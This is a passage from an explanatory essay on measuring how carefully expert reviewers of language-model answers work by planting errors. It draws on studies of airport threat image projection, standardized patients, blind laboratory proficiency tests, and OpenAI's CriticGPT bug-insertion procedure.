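The expertise gap makes this distance hard for the researcher to calculate. Suppose that three quarters of the planted errors in the "neither" group, or 15% of all planted errors, involve a tablet that does not exist, and that no natural errors do. The physician can split the group into one part with 15% of the planted errors and none of the natural ones, and another with 5% of the planted errors and 75% of the natural ones. The distance rises to (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.70)/2 = 0.70.

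Splitting a group can raise the distance but never lower it. So if the physician notices everything the researcher does and more, the distance the researcher calculates is either right or too small. She could avoid this problem by testing whether reviewers can tell planted errors from natural ones.

### Why one catch rate is not enough

Because a catch rate depends on r, h and d, physicians with different values of these can have the same catch rate. Suppose the researcher knows only that a physician caught 67.5% of the errors she planted. He may recognize no plants and find 67.5% of all errors. He may be the gamer from the table, who finds 42.75% of the natural errors. Or he may recognize 67.5% of the planted errors, flag those, and approve everything else unread, in which case he finds no natural errors unless he mistakes some for plants.

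Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of C, the rate at which the physician catches planted errors, but it does not narrow the gap between C and D. When he catches 17 out of 20, a 95% confidence interval for C runs from roughly 64% to 95%. With 2,000 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would shrink to within two points of 85%.

She can say more if she knows that r is below some limit. The physician cannot catch more than all the planted errors he suspects, so h is at most 1. Rearranging the formula for C then gives

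d ≥ (C − r)/(1 − r).

If the reviewer's catch rate is 85% and he recognizes at most half of the planted errors, d is at least 0.35/0.5, or 70%. The minimum rises to about 81% if he recognizes at most a fifth of them, and falls to zero if he may recognize as many as 85%. The same minimums apply to his working detection rate, provided that planted and natural errors are equally hard and he works no less carefully on answers he suspects. A high catch rate is therefore good evidence of careful work when recognition is rare.

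### Ranking reviewers by catch rate

Catch rates that are too high still rank reviewers correctly if the reviewers differ only in how well they read the answers they do not suspect. When r, f and h are the same for everyone, a higher d raises both C and D. But reviewers also differ in how well they recognize plants, and this can reverse the ranking.

Suppose one physician recognizes no planted errors and finds 60% of all errors, so his catch rate and working detection rate are both 60%. A colleague recognizes 60% of the planted errors and never mistakes a natural error for a planted one. He finds every error he recognizes as planted, but only 20% of the rest. His catch rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 68%, but his working detection rate is 20%. In answers with 50 natural errors, the first physician finds 30 and the colleague finds 10. A company that renews only the contract with the higher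 catch rate will keep the colleague.

The order reverses whenever their biases differ by more than their working detection rates do. Here the colleague's catch rate is 48 points too high and the first physician's is accurate, but the first physician leads by only 40 points on natural errors.

The same problem can arise when an auditor follows one reviewer over time. Suppose a physician starts out recognizing no plants and finds 60% of all errors. A year later he has learned the signatures, so he recognizes half of the planted errors and skims the rest. His figures now match those of the gamer in the table. His catch rate has risen from 60% to 67.5%, while his working detection rate has fallen from 60% to 42.75%. An auditor who sees only the catch rate might conclude that he has improved.

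Something similar has happened with real physicians. In *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error* (2011), Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey reanalysed two earlier studies that used the same actors and cases. In one, the actors visited 111 board-certified internists (specialists in adult medicine) unannounced. In the other, 59 fourth-year medical students examined the actors at a test centre, knowing they were actors.

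The students did better on all three measures. The internists' odds of following up a medical warning sign were 0.45 times those of the students. If 70% of the students had followed it up, for example, about 51% of the internists would have. The odds ratio was 0.66 for following up a hint about the patient's circumstances and 0.43 for planning appropriate care.

Schwartz and colleagues attribute the students' better performance to their knowing about the test, because they assume that the internists were more competent and at least as motivated. That assumption is plausible, but the two groups also worked in different places, and the students may have practised this kind of interview more recently, so the size of the effect of knowing is uncertain. An auditor makes a similar comparison when one physician has learned to recognize her planted errors and another has not, except that she doesn't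 know which physician is which.

### Whether recognition is itself a sign of expertise

One objection is that recognizing planted errors shows expertise. A physician has to know the drug to realize that no 50 mg tablet exists, so it seems unfair to treat his success as a flaw in the measurement.

This is partly true. If the model also invents tablets, the knowledge that helps him catch planted errors helps him catch natural ones too. The clue is then less specific to planted errors, so f rises along with r and the gap shrinks. A clue equally common in both kinds of error creates no gap, and catching the planted errors that have it is part of a reviewer's job.

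But the researcher wants to know how carefully the reviewer reads, and knowledge is only part of that. Work psychologists distinguish *maximum performance*, what people can do when they know someone is evaluating them, from *typical performance*, what they do day to day. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, studied the difference with 138 participants who spent an hour and a half looking up prices in two retailers' online catalogues. They chose a task that was easy to learn but tiring, and eight people left early because they found it too strenuous or too boring.

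Participants put in more effort under maximum performance conditions, and their results depended more on knowledge and skill and less on how much effort each person chose to make. The participants were student volunteers comparing prices, so the effects may differ in size for physicians. But reviewing hundreds of model answers, like comparing prices, takes sustained attention and can be dull.

A physician who recognizes planted errors knows when he is being tested. He may be unable to concentrate fully on 400 answers, but he can probably do it for 20. His h then mostly reflects how well he can review, while his d reflects how he reviews when he thinks no one is checking. The researcher planted errors to learn about d, but two physicians with the same medical knowledge can have the same h and very different values of d.

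If she wanted to know how much medicine he knows, an open test would be better, because noticing curly quotation marks would not raise his score.

### Whether recognizable checks improve the work anyway

Another objection is that checks can be useful even when reviewers recognize them, because they remind people to work carefully. The evidence for this comes from crowd work. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested several ways of improving such work at Amazon. They asked workers to draw a box around every face in a photograph. The 140 photographs contained 1 to 14 faces each, and workers did worse as the number of faces rose.

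The researchers measured accuracy by how well a worker's boxes matched the correct ones. For each face, they divided the area where the two boxes overlapped by the total area the boxes covered together, and they counted a missed face as zero. Without any intervention, the average score was 73.7 out of 100.

One method they tried was *visible gold*. Some photographs were gold questions, and after submitting one, the worker was told it had been a test and shown the correct boxes beside his own, with a list of what he had missed. When gold questions appeared at a steady rate throughout the job, the average rose from the original 73.7 to 75.5. None of the other methods beat the original. Paying more for photographs with more faces gave 69.1, and a low basic payment with a bonus for each correctly labelled face gave 59.5.

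Hettiachchi and colleagues then built a stronger version. It showed gold questions often at the start and less often later, and displayed the worker's current accuracy in a banner. It also offered bonuses and blocked workers who kept failing. The average rose to 79.3, mostly because workers did better on photographs with many faces. They also spent less time on each task, an average of 168 seconds compared with 183 seconds without visible gold.

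Some of this improvement may have come from careless workers leaving, which would raise the average even if nobody else became more careful. Many workers left after a few tasks when they met the checks, and the stronger version also removed some. Raising the average this way may suit a company with thousands of crowd workers, but a company with six physicians needs those six to improve.

A more important difference from the medical case is that the gold questions were revealed only after the worker had submitted his answer. The researchers delayed the feedback and varied the position of the regular gold questions so that workers could not guess which tasks were tests. The study is therefore good evidence for giving feedback after hidden tests, but it does not show what happens when a reviewer recognizes a test while working on it. The experiment with clothing and shoe reviews described earlier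 is closer to that situation, and its workers still did well on the unmarked questions, though they knew who had supplied the warnings.

Recognition can also weaken the incentive to read carefully. Suppose the physician suspects every answer that contains a contradictory number, which includes 12 planted answers and 8 real ones. Only 8 of the other 380 answers are plants, so the chance that any one of them is a test is about 2% instead of 5%. If he could recognize every plant, the chance for the remaining answers would be zero.

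Even if visible gold did make physicians more careful, the medical researcher could not use the catch rate to measure the improvement, because she knows the right verdict only for the answers she altered. Hettiachchi and colleagues could measure improvement in their study because they had the correct boxes for every photograph.

Suppose she introduces visible gold and the gamer from the table starts reading unsuspected answers more carefully, so that d rises from 40% to 60%. His catch rate rises from 67.5% to 77.5%, and his working detection rate rises from 42.75% to 61.75%. But the feedback also gives him labelled examples of her planted errors. If he uses them only to recognize more plants, and r rises from 0.5 to 0.68, she would see almost the same catch rate, 77.4%, but he would find no more natural errors than before.

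Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that the feedback could also help workers who pool what they know through a plug-in, as in the attack described earlier.

Visible gold also lets reviewers object when the official answer is wrong, as it would be for the five-day course of amoxicillin.

She could reveal some planted errors to the physician after he submits his work, so that he can learn from them and dispute them, and keep a second set secret for measurement. The second set would need to have different telltale signs from the first, because otherwise the feedback would teach him to recognize both.

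## How large the distortion is where it has been measured

Many airports routinely add fake weapons to the X-ray images that their security screeners check, a practice called *threat image projection*. Software merges a recorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener learns immediately whether he caught the weapon. Real weapons are so rare that he would otherwise get almost no feedback, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see.

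Airports also judge screeners by their hit rate, a catch rate that measures the share of projected weapons each screener reports. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. If screeners caught projected weapons because the images looked fake, airports would retrain the wrong people.

### What gives a projected weapon away

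The software has to choose a weapon, position and angle it, and adjust its colour and brightness to match what lies above and below it. Any of these steps can leave a trace, which researchers in this field call an artifact. In *Airport security contradictions*, an ethnography of an Italian airport, Bassetti (2018) reported that screeners recognized some projected weapons because they looked artificial.

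In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) tried to find out how common such images are. They first interviewed nine screeners, five of whom had seen weapons in odd positions or at odd angles. They also asked whether anything outside the image gave a projection away, such as a noise from the computer or a short delay. All nine said no, so the signatures were in the images themselves and not in how the computer handled them.

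Next, 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 projected images from the airport's own machines. At least 12 screeners rated each image on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted an artifact as present if the average, after rounding, was five or more. Two kinds were common:

- In a *placement artifact*, the weapon seems to pass through another object. A bomb might appear inside the solid heel of a shoe. Screeners found this in 17% of the images.
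- In an *alignment artifact*, the weapon lies at an angle that doesn't fit its surroundings, such as a bomb tilted at 45 degrees among neatly packed, horizontal belongings. They found this in 15%.

At least one of the two appeared in 24% of the images. No image averaged five or more for odd colours, sizes or edges, and when a screener reported one of these, usually no other screener did.

The screeners also judged that 26% of the images showed an unrealistic scenario, meaning a weapon where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. With these included, 34% of the images were unrealistic in some way.

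Most of the artifacts were in images of trays of loose items, such as shoes, jackets and keys. About 45% of the images with loose items had an artifact, compared with 7% of those with a bag or suitcase. An X-ray of a packed bag often doesn't show which object is on top of which, so many more positions look plausible.

We can't infer from the 24% figure how often screeners recognize projected weapons at work. The raters had spent an hour learning about artifacts, could have the software frame the weapon in red, and had no reason to hurry. When the researchers asked them simply whether an image looked artificial, they said yes for only 14% of images. On the other hand, they could report only what they consciously noticed, and they rarely see a real bomb on an X-ray, so they might not know if its colour was wrong.

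### Whether artifacts help screeners find the weapon

The same researchers then tested whether artifacts make weapons easier to find. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 professional screeners who had not taken part in the ratings completed a simulated screening task. The task used the same 600 images, each in one version with the weapon and one without. Each screener saw 150 images with a weapon and 450 without, and never saw both versions of the same image. Screeners reported a weapon by double-clicking on its location. At least 20 screeners judged each weapon, so the researchers could calculate a miss rate for every image.

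Screeners missed fewer weapons in images with stronger artifacts of either kind. This doesn't show that artifacts help screeners find weapons, because artifacts are most common in trays and simple bags, where fewer objects obscure the weapon. To separate the two effects, the researchers used a *path model*, a set of regression equations in which they specified beforehand which features could affect which others.

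In their model, the difficulty of the weapon itself, the complexity of the baggage and the choice between bag and tray come first. These can affect how far other objects cover the weapon and whether there is an artifact, and all of these features can affect the miss rate. The model estimates the direct effect of each feature with the others held constant:

| Feature of the image | Direct effect on the miss rate |
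|---|---|
| The weapon is hard to recognize in any baggage | 0.50 |
| Other objects cover the weapon | 0.30 |
| Alignment artifact | −0.16 |
| Placement artifact | −0.03 |
| Bag instead of tray | −0.03 |
| Complex baggage | −0.02 |

These numbers are in standard deviations. If the alignment rating rises by one standard deviation, for example, the miss rate falls by 0.16 of a standard deviation. The last three effects are too small to distinguish from zero. Complex baggage makes weapons harder to find indirectly, because more objects cover them.

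Screeners found misaligned weapons more easily, but the model gave no clear evidence that misplacement helped them. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that this is because people perceive an object's orientation before they know what the object is, so a tilted bomb attracts attention. To see that a bomb passes through a shoe, a screener must first tell the two apart, and by then he has probably found the bomb. This explanation is plausible but untested. The lack of a placement effect is also uncertain, because the two artifacts often occur together and their effects are hard to separate. The 95% confidence interval for placement artifacts runs from −0.13 to 0.07, so a modest benefit remains possible.

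The researchers then estimated what the miss rate would be without alignment artifacts. Images with an artifact scored an average of 2.17 points higher on the alignment scale than images without one. Each point on the scale lowered the miss rate by about three percentage points, so an artifact lowered it by about 2.17 × 3 = 6.5 percentage points. About one image in six had an artifact, so the average reduction across all images was about 6.5/6 = 1.1 percentage points. Without artifacts, the miss rate at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Rescaling this estimate by the confidence interval for the alignment effect gives an increase of roughly 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points.

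#### The argument that screeners do not rely on artifacts

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that screeners mainly search for weapons rather than artifacts. They point out that the weapon's difficulty and the objects covering it together have about five times the effect of misalignment. They argue that a screener who found weapons only through alignment artifacts would catch about one in six, whereas screeners at the airport caught 88%.

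The second argument rules out only the extreme case in which screeners look for nothing but artifacts. The lower limit derived earlier, d ≥ (C − r)/(1 − r), also limits how much recognition could raise the hit rate in less extreme cases. Suppose screeners recognized all the images that the raters found unrealistic in any way, 34% of the total, and caught every weapon in them. They would still have to catch (0.88 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or about 82%, of the other weapons to reach 88% overall. Recognition would then raise the hit rate by only about six points. This calculation assumes that all the weapons are equally hard to find and that screeners recognize only the images the raters found unrealistic.

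The study is correlational. The researchers did not compare the same bomb in the same bag at different tilts, so their estimates are only as reliable as the path model's assumptions. The images came from a single airport and showed each bag from one angle. Newer machines show several views or a three-dimensional image, which may produce different artifacts.

The experiment also could not show gaming. The screeners knew they were doing a simulated task, so recognizing a projected weapon could not help them work out when someone was checking their work. The result therefore concerns how oddities help people find an error, and it provides little evidence about whether screeners at a real checkpoint search less carefully when they see nothing artificial.

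### Why simple bags distorted the hit rate more

When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the images with simple baggage, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. That would lower the airport's rate from 88% to about 78% and nearly double the share of missed weapons. Leaving out these images also removes most artifacts, since only 6% of the remaining images have one, but by the model's estimate this can explain only about one of the ten points.

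An artifact can raise the hit rate only if the screener would otherwise have missed the weapon. Artifacts are most common where weapons are already easy to see, so they often raise the hit rate only slightly there. But a weapon in plain view is easier to find even if nothing about it looks artificial.

The same can happen with text. Suppose a physician would normally find 60% of the planted errors. If curly quotation marks beside a fifth of them raise his chance of catching those to 80%, his overall catch rate rises by 0.2 × 20, or four points. If instead half of the planted errors are so blatant that he finds 95% of them, it rises by 0.5 × 35, or 17.5 points. The researcher might clean up her formatting and remove only the smaller distortion.

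The ten points at the airport depend on an assumption about where terrorists would hide a weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues reason that they would probably choose complex baggage, so the hit rate for simple baggage overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. That is sensible, but real attacks are too rare to check it. A language model's mistakes aren't deliberately hidden, and some are blatant. The medical researcher therefore can't assume that natural errors are harder to spot than the ones she planted, but she can have experts examine a sample of them.

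Tests for firearms examiners show the effect of difficulty when everyone knows about the test. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, discuss commercial tests in which examiners compare marks on bullets to decide whether the same gun fired them. Error rates on these tests are usually 1% or less. In a 2023 test, examiners compared four bullets with one from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. One came from a different type of firearm, and only one of 279 examiners wrongly matched it to the known gun. For the other three bullets, 19.2% of the answers were false matches.

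The examiners knew they were taking a test throughout, so recognition cannot explain the difference. Some of the errors occurred instead because a few examiners had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results and guessed. A false match is also a different mistake from overlooking an error. But a test made up only of bullets like the easy one would have made it seem that these examiners hardly ever make mistakes. Scurich and Albright report that the president of the company that supplies the tests acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

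Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more weapons into complex baggage while keeping some in simple baggage. In their earlier study, they said some weapons should stay in trays because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to the trays. The medical researcher has a similar reason to keep some blatant errors, since the model also makes them.

A hit rate that is too high might still rank screeners correctly. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* defends this use by citing evidence that screeners with higher hit rates also do better on a certification test. But screeners know they are being tested during certification, so this evidence shows that the hit rate reflects their skill, not that they use that skill on every bag.

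### Physicians who suspect that a patient is an actor

Studies with standardized patients, the actors described earlier, come closer to measuring recognition than the airport studies do, because researchers often ask physicians whether they suspected that a patient was an actor. In the airport studies, nobody asked screeners during their ordinary work whether they thought a weapon was projected.

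Carol Franz and colleagues examined this in *Caught in the Act?* (Health Services Research, 2006). Eighteen trained actors made 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary care physicians in three American cities. They portrayed either major depression or adjustment disorder, a milder condition. They asked for a particular brand of antidepressant, asked for an antidepressant in general, or did not ask for a drug. Within two weeks of each visit, the physician filled in a form asking whether they had suspected an actor, and the researchers got back all but two forms.

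The detection rate was 5% counting only unambiguous detection and 23.6% counting any degree of suspicion. In 12.8% of visits, the physician correctly identified the actor before or during the appointment. This figure matters most for an audit, because a suspicion that arises afterwards can't affect how the physician treated the patient.

Rates of 5% to 20% are typical of such studies, but some fall well outside this range:

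| Study | Detection rate | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* | 0% | No doctor voiced suspicion |
| Three reports in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* | 3% | The clinician realized that the patient was not genuine |
| Franz and colleagues | 5% to 23.6% | A form after each visit, with stricter and looser definitions |
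| Kahan and colleagues | 43% | A survey of residents after the visits |

These studies differ in how they asked and in how convincing the actors were, and detection also varied with the setting. Franz and colleagues found that suspicion was less common in health maintenance organizations (American insurers that provide care through their own networks) than in practices with a single doctor. Kahan and colleagues found more detection in inner-city clinics than in middle-class ones, and they recommended more convincing actors for studies of residents who have experience with simulated patients. If experience helps physicians detect actors, a reviewer who has worked for months on audited batches may also recognize more planted errors than a newcomer.

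#### Whether detection changed how physicians behaved

The residents in Kahan and colleagues' study scored substantially higher when they detected the actor. The physicians in Franz and colleagues' study rarely believed that their suspicions had affected their behavior. When their suspicion was high, they referred the actor to a mental health professional more often, but Franz and colleagues found no evidence that they prescribed antidepressants or recommended follow-up differently.

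The two results may differ because the studies measured different things. Kahan and colleagues scored residents partly with a checklist, and a resident who suspects a test can raise his score by asking a few more questions. Prescribing is a single decision, and a physician who knows he is being watched may still think the same drug is right. Suspicion might not have caused the difference in referrals, since something odd about an actor's story could prompt both suspicion and a referral.

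An auditor's catch rate is more like the checklist. The physician can raise it by rereading a suspicious answer, without changing his opinion about what counts as an error.

As a rough illustration, suppose that physicians perform 20 percentage points better when they detect an actor and never mistake a real patient for one. The 20 points are invented because neither study's abstract gives a comparable figure. If physicians detect 12.8% of the actors in time, measured performance is too high by 0.128 × 20, or about 2.6 points. With the 43% detection rate in Kahan and colleagues' study, it would be too high by about 8.7 points, if all the residents detected the actors in time.

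### Laboratory tests in which every planted item is recognized

Laboratories that analyse blood and urine take proficiency tests, most of which are open. The samples are labelled as tests and arrive on a schedule announced in advance, so the laboratory recognizes every planted item. In the formula, r is 1, and f is 0 because the laboratory doesn't mistake pat  ients' samples for tests. The gap C − D is then h − d, the difference between how well the laboratory works when it knows about the test and how well it works otherwise. Researchers can estimate this difference by sending similar samples both openly and blind.

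In *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples*, LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues (1977) added drugs to urine and used it to test laboratories. Hospital administrators and methadone centre officials sent the samples to their usual laboratories as though they came from patients. The same laboratories received identical samples openly by mail, through a programme run by the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the American public health agency. Most laboratories performed acceptably on the open samples, but many did poorly on the blind ones.

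The CDC later ran more blind surveys. Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*, concluded from these surveys that a good result on a mailed test does not necessarily mean good work on patients' specimens. They found blind surveys difficult to conduct but recommended them wherever possible.

In *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) compared laboratories' measurements of lead in blood when the laboratories knew they were being tested (open samples) and when they did not (blind samples). They classified 17.7% of the blind results as unacceptable, compared with 4.5% of the open ones. They estimate that about 60% of laboratories make special efforts on open samples. In most cases, however, the differences between blind and open results were too small to matter clinically.

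A laboratory can improve its results on open samples without becoming more skilled. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that analyse a test sample several times and report the average, though they analyse a real sample only once. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop their other work to concentrate on the test and recalibrate their instruments.

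Averaging alone could produce a gap about as large as the one Parsons and colleagues found. Suppose a laboratory's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and 17.7% of single measurements fall outside the acceptable limits. The limits then lie 1.35 standard deviations from the true value. Averaging two independent measurements divides the standard deviation by √2, so the same limits are now 1.35 × 1.41, or about 1.91, standard deviations from the true value, and only about 5.6% of the averages fall outside them. This is an illustration, and Parsons and colleagues' laboratories may have done something else.

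A physician who suspects a planted error can do something similar by reading the answer twice. If he finds 60% of errors the first time and 60% of the remaining errors the second time, he finds 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 84%, in total. In practice the gain would be smaller, because he would probably miss some errors twice for the same reason, such as not knowing the drug.

Open and blind results can differ for reasons besides effort. A blind sample goes through the ordinary route, where someone could mislabel it or store it badly before the laboratory handles it. In forensic science, *Blind testing in firearms* notes that open tests differ from casework in their packaging, paperwork and distribution. Partly because of such differences, a crime laboratory in Houston began submitting mock cases as if they were real, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality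 Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*.

In medicine, Schwartz and colleagues' comparison of internists with students, described earlier, points the same way. They consider their estimate of the difference a lower bound because the internists were presumably more competent, which would have hidden part of the difference.

### What carries over to experts who review text

None of these studies measured how often experts recognize planted errors in text, and neither did Kates and colleagues' experiment with radiology reports.

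The measured differences are smaller than the 55 points between h and d in the invented example of the gamer. An alignment artifact improved detection by 6.5 points, and knowing about a blood lead test was associated with an improvement of 13 points. If the physician gained 13 points from recognition and recognized half of the planted errors but no natural ones, his measured catch rate would be 6.5 points too high. These results give reason to doubt that a gap as large as the gamer's is common. But a physician alone with 400 answers may find it easier to skim than a screener, who could let a bomb through, or a laboratory, which follows set procedures for each sample.

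The effect of a particular artifact is also unlikely to transfer from screeners to physicians. A tilted bomb stands out at a glance, and curly quotation marks or a missing bullet point might too. A contradiction between two doses is more like a bomb inside the heel of a shoe, because the physician has to understand both sentences before he sees the problem. By then he may already have noticed the wrong dose. Or he may have read "50 mg" without taking it in, and go back to check when he reads "10 mg" later. The contradiction then helps him, even though the placement artifact had no clear effect on screeners.

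Screeners get immediate feedback on every projected weapon, so they have had many chances to learn what projections look like. Artifacts still had only a small effect, which is mildly reassuring for an auditor who gives her reviewers less feedback.

But the airport's software starts with an X-ray of a real weapon, so it may put the weapon in the wrong place but doesn't have to invent one. The medical researcher writes the error herself and may invent a tablet that no pharmacy sells. The closest airport equivalent is the gun on top of the purse, which looks wrong to someone who knows how people hide weapons. Screeners judged about a quarter of the images unrealistic in this sense, but the path model did not include unrealistic scenarios as a separate feature. The estimate of 1.1 points therefore leaves out the kind of signature that the expertise gap is most likely to produce.

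## Planted errors written by experts or generated by models

Expert reviewers can tell that the medical researcher planted an error when it involves a tablet that no pharmacy sells. She could instead pay a cardiologist to write the errors, or have a language model generate them. Either has far more medical knowledge than she does and would rarely make a mistake that no practitioner would make. But the planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes in the real answers, and medical knowledge alone doesn't guarantee that.

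### What changes when an expert writes the errors

In the answer about the invented blood-pressure drug, the researcher changed a 5 mg tablet to a 50 mg one. A cardiologist planting the error might change it to a 10 mg tablet instead, which exists and is below the daily maximum but is twice the correct starting dose. The cardiologist would also change the next step from 10 mg to 20 mg, so that the answer still has the doctor raise the dose. Nothing in the answer would suggest that someone had altered it, so the reviewing physician would have to know the drug to object.

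The total variation distance shows how much this could help. In the earlier example it was 0.70, because 60% of the researcher's errors contained a contradictory number and another 15% involved a tablet that does not exist. Suppose the cardiologist invents no tablets and leaves a contradiction in 20% of her errors, the same share as among natural errors. Her wording still clashes with the model's in another 20%, compared with 5% of natural errors. The distance is then (0 + 0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15. If the physician finds 95% of errors in answers he suspects and 40% in the rest, recognition can raise the catch rate by at most 0.15 × (95 − 40), or about 8 percentage points, down from about 38 with the researcher's errors.

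An expert's habits can still show in the errors they write. A cardiologist who teaches a course on drug interactions may write a set of 20 errors in which six are overlooked interactions, and a physician who reviews the whole set may notice the pattern.

Experts may also prefer to plant instructive mistakes. A cardiologist who has to invent an error will probably think of one with a clear explanation, like a wrong option in a multiple-choice exam. Many natural errors are less clear, such as vague advice or a claim that is wrong for some patients and acceptable for others. If every planted error is clearly wrong for one reason, the reviewer can learn to expect that.

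The cardiologist is also more familiar with doctors' mistakes than with those of language models. The senior physician in the Polish examination project found medical terms that were half Polish and half English, which a doctor asked to write a believable error would be unlikely to invent.

### How OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that criticizes code written by ChatGPT. To get code with known bugs, OpenAI paid contractors to insert them into ChatGPT's output. These contractors came from the same pool as those who reviewed code, and the reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. On average, then, the people who planted the bugs had about as much expertise as the reviewers.

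Each contractor followed these steps:

1. Edit an answer that ChatGPT had written so that it contains a subtle bug.
2. Write an explanation of the bug, as if he had found it while reviewing the code.
3. Run a model critic on the altered code three times and check that it misses the bug at least once.
4. Compare and rate several critiques of the altered code.

The third step removes easy bugs. A bug passes if the critic misses it at least once in three runs, which happens with probability 1 − p³ if the critic finds it with probability p on each run. A bug that the critic finds half of the time passes in 87.5% of cases, one it finds 90% of the time in 27%, and one it finds 99% of the time in 3%. OpenAI did not enforce the rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the research team and the critics to find.

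McAleese and colleagues compared the inserted bugs with bugs found in ordinary review, where a contractor had given ChatGPT's code a low rating and pointed out a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. McAleese and colleagues also describe the distribution of inserted bugs as "quite different" from that of the model's natural errors, and list this among the main limitations.

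The natural bugs in the comparison were ones that a reviewer had already found, so it does not show that inserted bugs are harder than natural bugs in general. Suppose a model makes 50 easy errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which they catch 20% of the time. On average, a first reviewer would find 45 easy errors and 10 hard ones. A second reviewer would catch about 77% of those 55 on average, but only 55% of all 100. An auditor who collects natural errors from old reviews would likewise get errors that are too easy.

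The OpenAI team also found evidence that ordinary review leaves natural errors behind. They ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, they showed the answer and the criticism to another contractor, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without criticisms, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. Some of this difference must come from CriticGPT selecting suspicious answers, but the first contractors had still missed real problems.

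The second step in the procedure may have made the inserted bugs less natural. A contractor who has to explain a bug the way a reviewer would will probably choose one that is in a single place and easy to describe, so this step encourages the same preference for instructive mistakes. McAleese and colleagues point out that complex bugs in real programs can be spread over many lines and hard to explain, and they did not study such bugs.

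Training on inserted bugs also taught one version of CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rarer among those bugs. A physician who gets feedback only on planted errors might similarly become better at finding those and pay less attention to kinds of error that the auditor never plants, even if he never recognizes a planted item. This is only an analogy, because training rewarded CriticGPT far more directly than occasional feedback rewards a person.

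The bug authors and reviewers came from the same hiring pool, but reviewers sometimes lacked knowledge that a task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. If the person who wrote a bug knows the library and the reviewer does not, missing the bug is weak evidence of how carefully the reviewer read. The same problem could arise when an auditor hires a cardiologist to write errors for a general practitioner to find.

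To check that the bugs were not trivial to detect, the OpenAI team trained other models, called discriminators, to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, and larger ones did steadily better. This suggests that the contractors left no obvious trace, such as odd spacing, that a small model could have learned to detect. The larger models may have detected signs of editing or the bugs themselves. The team did not ask human reviewers to tell tampered code from untouched code.

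### How a model generates a planted error

McAleese and colleagues suggested having models insert the bugs as a next step, since the results might be closer to what an assistant ordinarily writes. By 2026, several groups were giving general-purpose language models written instructions to plant errors in scientific papers and research designs. They did this to test AI reviewers, so their evidence is more about how to make planted errors than about how people respond to them.

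For example, suppose the model's answer about the blood-pressure drug had correctly told the patient to have her potassium checked within two weeks.

1. *Choose a passage.* A program lists the sentences where a change would matter, such as doses, intervals and warnings, and picks the one about potassium.
2. *Plan the error.* A model describes the flaw before it writes anything. Here, the answer will give monitoring advice that suits patients with healthy kidneys.
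3. *Alter the passage.* The model replaces "within two weeks" with "at your next yearly blood test".
4. *Keep the rest consistent.* If a later sentence mentions "the result of your two-week test", the model changes that too.
5. *Validate the result.* Someone confirms that the altered advice is wrong for this patient and looks for leftover signs of editing.

The altered answer now contains the natural error from the original example. This procedure can produce such an error, but the researcher would need a physician for the last step.

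Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, used a similar procedure for machine learning experiments. They built 1,858 pairs of experiment designs from papers at three leading conferences. One design in each pair describes an experiment from the paper, and the other is an edited version with a flaw, such as a comparison that gives one method more tuning than another. A model planned each flaw before editing the design, so that the change would affect the method and not just the style. The median design has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changed 2.0% of the text, or roughly 21 words.

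Other models then checked whether the altered detail in each pair differed from the paper, whether it changed the experiment a researcher would run, and whether a reader could detect the flaw without seeing the paper. The last check was for unnatural prose or anything else that would reveal which design was altered. If a pair failed a check, the researchers allowed one repair or retry before discarding it.

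Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, inserted 3,365 errors into 74 papers from eight fields. A program scanned each paper's source text for equations, proofs and suitable paragraphs. One model selected some of them and wrote a replacement for each, with an explanation of why it was wrong. A program threw out replacements that left the text unchanged, overlapped with another edit or broke the formatting. A second model then answered four questions about each of the others:

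- Is the altered passage well formed when read on its own?
- Does the paper contain evidence of what the passage should say, or is the flaw evident from the passage itself?
- Does the alteration contradict that evidence or introduce such a flaw?
- Is the change merely a typo or a cosmetic difference?

The researchers kept an error if the answers were yes, yes, yes and no.

#### Why a convenient check can leave a signature

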